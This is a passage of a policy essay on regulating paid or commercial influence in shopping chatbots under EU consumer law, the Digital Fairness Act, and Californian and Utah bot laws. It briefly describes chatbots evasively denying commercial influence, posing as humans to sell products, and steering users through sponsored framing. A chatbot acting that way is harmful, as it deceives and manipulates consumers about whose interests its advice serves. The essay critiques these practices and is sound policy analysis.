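This resembles the disclosure that halved a chatbot's persuasive effect in the British experiment on political views. The duty should fall on the shop, even if another company provides the chatbot, because the shop knows its own margins.

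The obvious objection is that people stop reading notices. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warned that one of the Digital Fairness Act's rules could become the new cookie banner. This is a strong objection to a notice in every chat saying that the company "may earn money from your purchases", which is true of nearly every company and therefore useless. It is weaker if the notice appears only when a payment or instruction favours particular products, because the notice would then be informative and a shop could avoid it by not slanting the advice. But participants in the British experiment saw only one notice, so it's unclear how they would have responded after seeing dozens.

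### A truthful answer on request

Some people will ignore a notice but ask the chatbot directly. In the 2024 experiment with advertising in chatbots, far more of the suspicious participants questioned the chatbot than clicked on the label. Consumer law already prohibits a false denial of commercial influence that is likely to affect a purchase. It less clearly prohibits the reply "I don't have any information about that", which a company could easily prefer.

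A duty to answer would have to cover such evasions, and instructing the model to be honest would not be enough. In case 4, separate software ranks the machines before the model writes anything. The model's input may include no information about commissions, and without it the model could deny any commercial influence.

The company would therefore have to record which payments and instructions affected each answer. When a customer asked about them, ordinary software could show the record as a fixed reply. If the shop had rented the chatbot, the provider would build this function and the shop would supply the facts.

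People who suspect nothing won't ask, so this design would be a poor replacement for a label or notice, though it would be easy to add to either.

### System prompts and trade secrets

Publishing commercial instructions would let outsiders check a shop's claims about its chatbot. Researchers were able to trace Grok's political slant to a single guideline because X had published its instructions. A shop's entry might read "Favours machines A, B and C; reason: profit margin; since 3 November". Regulators would need the full prompt and its earlier versions, because a shop can change the text in a minute.

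A rule limited to system prompts would be easy to avoid. The shop could delete the instruction and give the same three machines extra points in its ranking software. The duty should therefore cover commercial preferences wherever the company stores them.

Companies can reasonably object that their instructions are trade secrets. A system prompt may have taken months to write and may contain confidential terms from suppliers. In case 5 it may also contain the lowest price the seller will accept, and publishing that would ruin the seller's negotiating position.

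But customers don't need any of that to learn that the shop favours three machines. EU consumer law already makes a similar distinction for comparison services, which must explain their main ranking parameters but not their algorithms. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also allows laws that require disclosure to the public or to authorities in the public interest. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep full prompts confidential, but not to hide the preference.

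An audit should also measure what the instruction does. Qiu and Mei propose three practical requirements for trustworthy commercial influence, in addition to its being ethically permissible:

- **Identification.** Users, auditors or regulators can find out that somebody intervened, and at what stage.
- **Influence estimation.** They can work out how the answer would have differed without the intervention.
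- **Contestability.** They can discount the influence, opt out of it or reverse it.

An auditor could ask the shop's chatbot the same 1,000 customer questions with and without the instruction and compare how often it recommended a favoured machine. The margin of error would be about four percentage points. Letting customers switch the preference off would make it contestable.

### Wider archives

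From January 2027, the DSA will require OpenAI to keep a public archive of ChatGPT's advertisements. Lawmakers could extend this duty to smaller chatbots that sell advertising, and state that it covers sponsored passages inside answers. Since a model may word the same sponsorship differently for each user, recording the advertiser's instruction and the number of answers affected would be more useful than keeping copies of the answers, which would also raise privacy problems.

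A rival manufacturer could search the archive and sue if a payment listed there had no label in the chat. An archive wouldn't help in case 3, because no outside company pays the shop.

### When there is no sentence to label

A harder objection is that commercial influence can spread through a whole answer, or through the model's training, with no particular sentence to mark as sponsored. Qiu and Mei take this seriously and distinguish four tiers of influence, which are progressively harder to detect:

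1. **Product mentions.** The chatbot names a particular coffee machine.
2. **Framing.** It makes a whole category look attractive, such as capsule machines.
3. **Redirection.** It steers the user towards an action, such as visiting a particular shop's website.
4. **Preference shaping.** Over many conversations, it changes what the user wants from coffee.

The mathematics of framing shows why a product label can miss it. Let x be a product, X a category, u the user's preferences and c the context. Then

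P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) P(X | u, c)

where the sum runs over the categories. Suppose one brand gets 50% of a chatbot's recommendations when it suggests a capsule machine and 5% when it suggests another type. If the chatbot suggests capsule machines to 30% of users, the brand gets 18.5% of all recommendations. If an association of capsule manufacturers pays to raise that 30% to 60%, the brand gets 32%. Nobody has paid for the brand's name, and the chatbot still picks it just as often within each category.

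Redirection can be equally hard to see. An AI agent that books travel may query Expedia but not Booking.com, and the user never finds out which options it left out. Perplexity's "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", which the company has reportedly phased out, were a more visible form of redirection that could carry a label.

The best reply to this objection is that there is a record of the payment, even if no particular sentence can be identified as sponsored. The company knows that capsule manufacturers pay it and can disclose this at the start of the session. A rule could require disclosure whenever such a contract or instruction exists, without anyone having to identify a sponsored passage.

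This reply works less well for measuring the influence. A company can measure the effect of a system prompt by removing it and comparing the answers. To do the same for sponsored training data, it would need a version of the model trained without that data, which could be very expensive to make. Models also favour some products when nobody has paid for it, and Qiu and Mei acknowledge that commercial framing is hard to separate from this ordinary bias.

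Researchers found little direct evidence that anyone uses preference shaping commercially. If a company did sell influence over its model's training, a notice would be of little help to users, because they couldn't discount the effect. There is a better case for banning such sales than for requiring a notice.

### Banning paid influence

A ban on paid influence over chatbots' answers would spare users from having to interpret disclosures. It would still allow labelled advertisements below the answer, so free chatbots could keep that source of income. OpenAI already promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic makes a broader promise for Claude. A ban would turn an existing promise into a legal duty for both companies, with little added burden.

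Qiu and Mei caution that not all commercial influence is harmful, since people with limited time may benefit when a system points them to a relevant product. A broad ban would also be absurd in case 3, because a shop has to be allowed to promote its own stock.

EU investment law offers a model for a narrower rule. Under MiFID II, a 2014 directive on financial markets, a firm that calls its investment advice independent can't keep commissions from the companies whose products it recommends. A similar rule could bar a comparison chatbot from calling itself impartial if it takes commissions that affect its ranking.

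A ban is best justified for dangerous products. Maier and colleagues accept that neither better prompts nor price-comparison websites protect a user in financial distress whose chatbot promotes payday loans. They think the only remaining protection is safety training of the model. A legal ban on paid recommendations for these loans would give companies a reason to do that training.

Banning paid influence doesn't remove the need for audits, because a hidden payment is just as hard to find when it is illegal as when it only needs a label.

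### California's bot law and a rule from Utah

California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, takes a different approach from Article 50(1). The law, which passed in 2018 and took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication, if the aim is to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot isn't liable.

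A commercial aim is therefore part of what triggers the Californian duty, whereas Article 50(1) applies whether or not the chatbot sells anything. But the two laws require companies to disclose nearly the same thing, and the Californian notice doesn't have to mention the commercial aim. If Marta, the shop's chatbot with a human name, poses as a person to sell a coffee machine, the Californian law could apply. It doesn't apply if a chatbot openly identifies itself as a bot but hides a payment from a brand.

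Utah's House Bill 452 (2025) is a closer model for commercial disclosure, though it covers only mental health chatbots. If such a chatbot advertises a product in a conversation, it must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product. The law also restricts the use of users' messages for choosing or customising advertisements.

If applied to shopping, Utah's wording would clearly cover case 2 and probably case 4. It would not cover the shop in case 3, because that shop has no agreement with anyone else.

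### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's explanatory memorandum lists new rules on deceptive interfaces, influencers, unfair personalisation, addictive design, pricing and contracts, but none on advertising inside a chatbot's answer. The proposal keeps the UCPD's existing rules on hidden advertising, so case 2 would remain illegal for the same reasons as today.

The preparatory work treated chatbots mainly as a customer-service problem. In the Commission's Fitness Check, a review of consumer law completed in 2024, 44% of consumers said they had struggled to resolve a problem because they could reach only a chatbot, and 64% were concerned about businesses using AI chatbots. Freshfields cautions that these surveys asked for subjective impressions and that their data is often limited. Neither figure concerns hidden advertising. The review came closer to that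 issue in discussing tools that buy things automatically and choose suppliers by opaque criteria.

That concern led to Article 26 of the proposal. It covers an "automated system", meaning software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. For example, they could let the system buy anything under €50 without confirmation.

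Article 26(4)(b) is the most important clause for commercial disclosure, and *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by lawyers at William Fry, calls it the sharpest in the Article. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has told it to buy without asking.

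Suppose the comparison chatbot in case 4 can also place orders, and a customer tells it to buy the best machine for under €200. It can buy one immediately if it earns no commission, but if it earns €15 on the machine it has picked, it must stop, reveal the payment and wait for the customer to confirm. An agent that always earns commissions would have to stop before every purchase, which the William Fry lawyers describe as "making autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". This requirement gives companies a reason to charge subscriptions instead, and could also train customers to click "confirm" without reading.

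Christoph Busch, a law professor, says the duty should prevent AI agents from becoming "double agents", according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The Commission's impact assessment cites Busch's work on AI agents. Before the Commission drafted the proposal, Busch had urged it to cover agents. He warned that the Act could otherwise be outdated on arrival, according to Tamim (2025) in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*.

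The clause may even cover the shop in case 3. According to the William Fry lawyers, Article 26 covers a retailer's own shopping assistant, and the recitals mention a merchant's product preferences. An instruction to favour three machines sounds much like such a preference. The main text fits less well, because it concerns conflicts of interest, and a shop can hardly have one with itself. The assistant must also be able to conclude the contract. If it gives the same advice but the customer has to click "buy" on the shop's ordinary page, Article 26 probably doesn't apply.

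The seller's agent in case 5 is probably outside Article 26 too, because it makes contracts for the seller and not for the consumer.

Article 12 of the proposal would also extend the ban on advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data, beyond the online platforms that the DSA already covers. This would close an important gap, because ChatGPT is probably not an online platform. The ban would not stop an advertiser from targeting people who seem lonely, unless apparent loneliness counts as health data. A broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities was the preferred option in the impact assessment, but Article 12 doesn't include it.

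Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and would let the Commission add to a blacklist of such designs without new legislation. The Commission could try to add unlabelled sponsored passages in chatbot answers to that list. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, not just digital practices. The Commission would then not need to settle whether a paid sentence is part of an interface's design.

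### Whether existing law is enough

The technology industry mainly objects that Europe already has enough law. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Digital Fairness Act: do we need new laws or simply better enforcement?* (2025) that a new Act would merely duplicate rules designed to adapt to new problems.

BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer federation, estimates the financial harm from unfair online practices at €7.9 billion or more a year. BEUC wants the law to require fairness by design and to redefine the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online. This could weaken a shop's argument that customers naturally expect its chatbot to be biased. The Portuguese consumer organisation DECO (2025) is more concerned about automated contracts, and wants explicit consent because people using a chatbot may not realise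 they have agreed to buy something.

Academics writing for the DSA Observatory (2026) make the broadest proposal, which is to extend the term "commercial practices" to all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online. The broader definition would make it easier to apply consumer law to framing and preference shaping, but it would also cover much that is harmless.

The industry is largely right about case 2. The law already prohibits hidden payments, but they are hard to find and prove, so more inspectors might achieve more than another prohibition. The industry is also right about case 1, apart from the gaps in the rules on targeting. But enforcement can't make the shop in case 3 reveal its instruction if the law doesn't require it to.

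New rules can also make enforcement easier. Under the UCPD's general rule, an authority has to show that a hidden commission was likely to change somebody's decision. It wouldn't have to show this under the Digital Fairness Act's new chapter, because a breach of that chapter would be unfair in itself.

In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' reactions, Busch expects the Act to close gaps that the DSA and the AI Act leave open, including the one for shopping agents. That seems right for agents that buy. Parliament and the Council could extend the disclosure duty in Article 26(4)(b) to chatbots that only advise, leaving out the confirmation because there would be no contract to confirm. The duty already covers payments and conflicts of interest, and it falls on the trader that offers the system.

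In early December 2026, neither institution had taken a position. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text entered into force and are expected to be fully binding by 2030 at the latest, according to the timetable accompanying the researchers' reactions.
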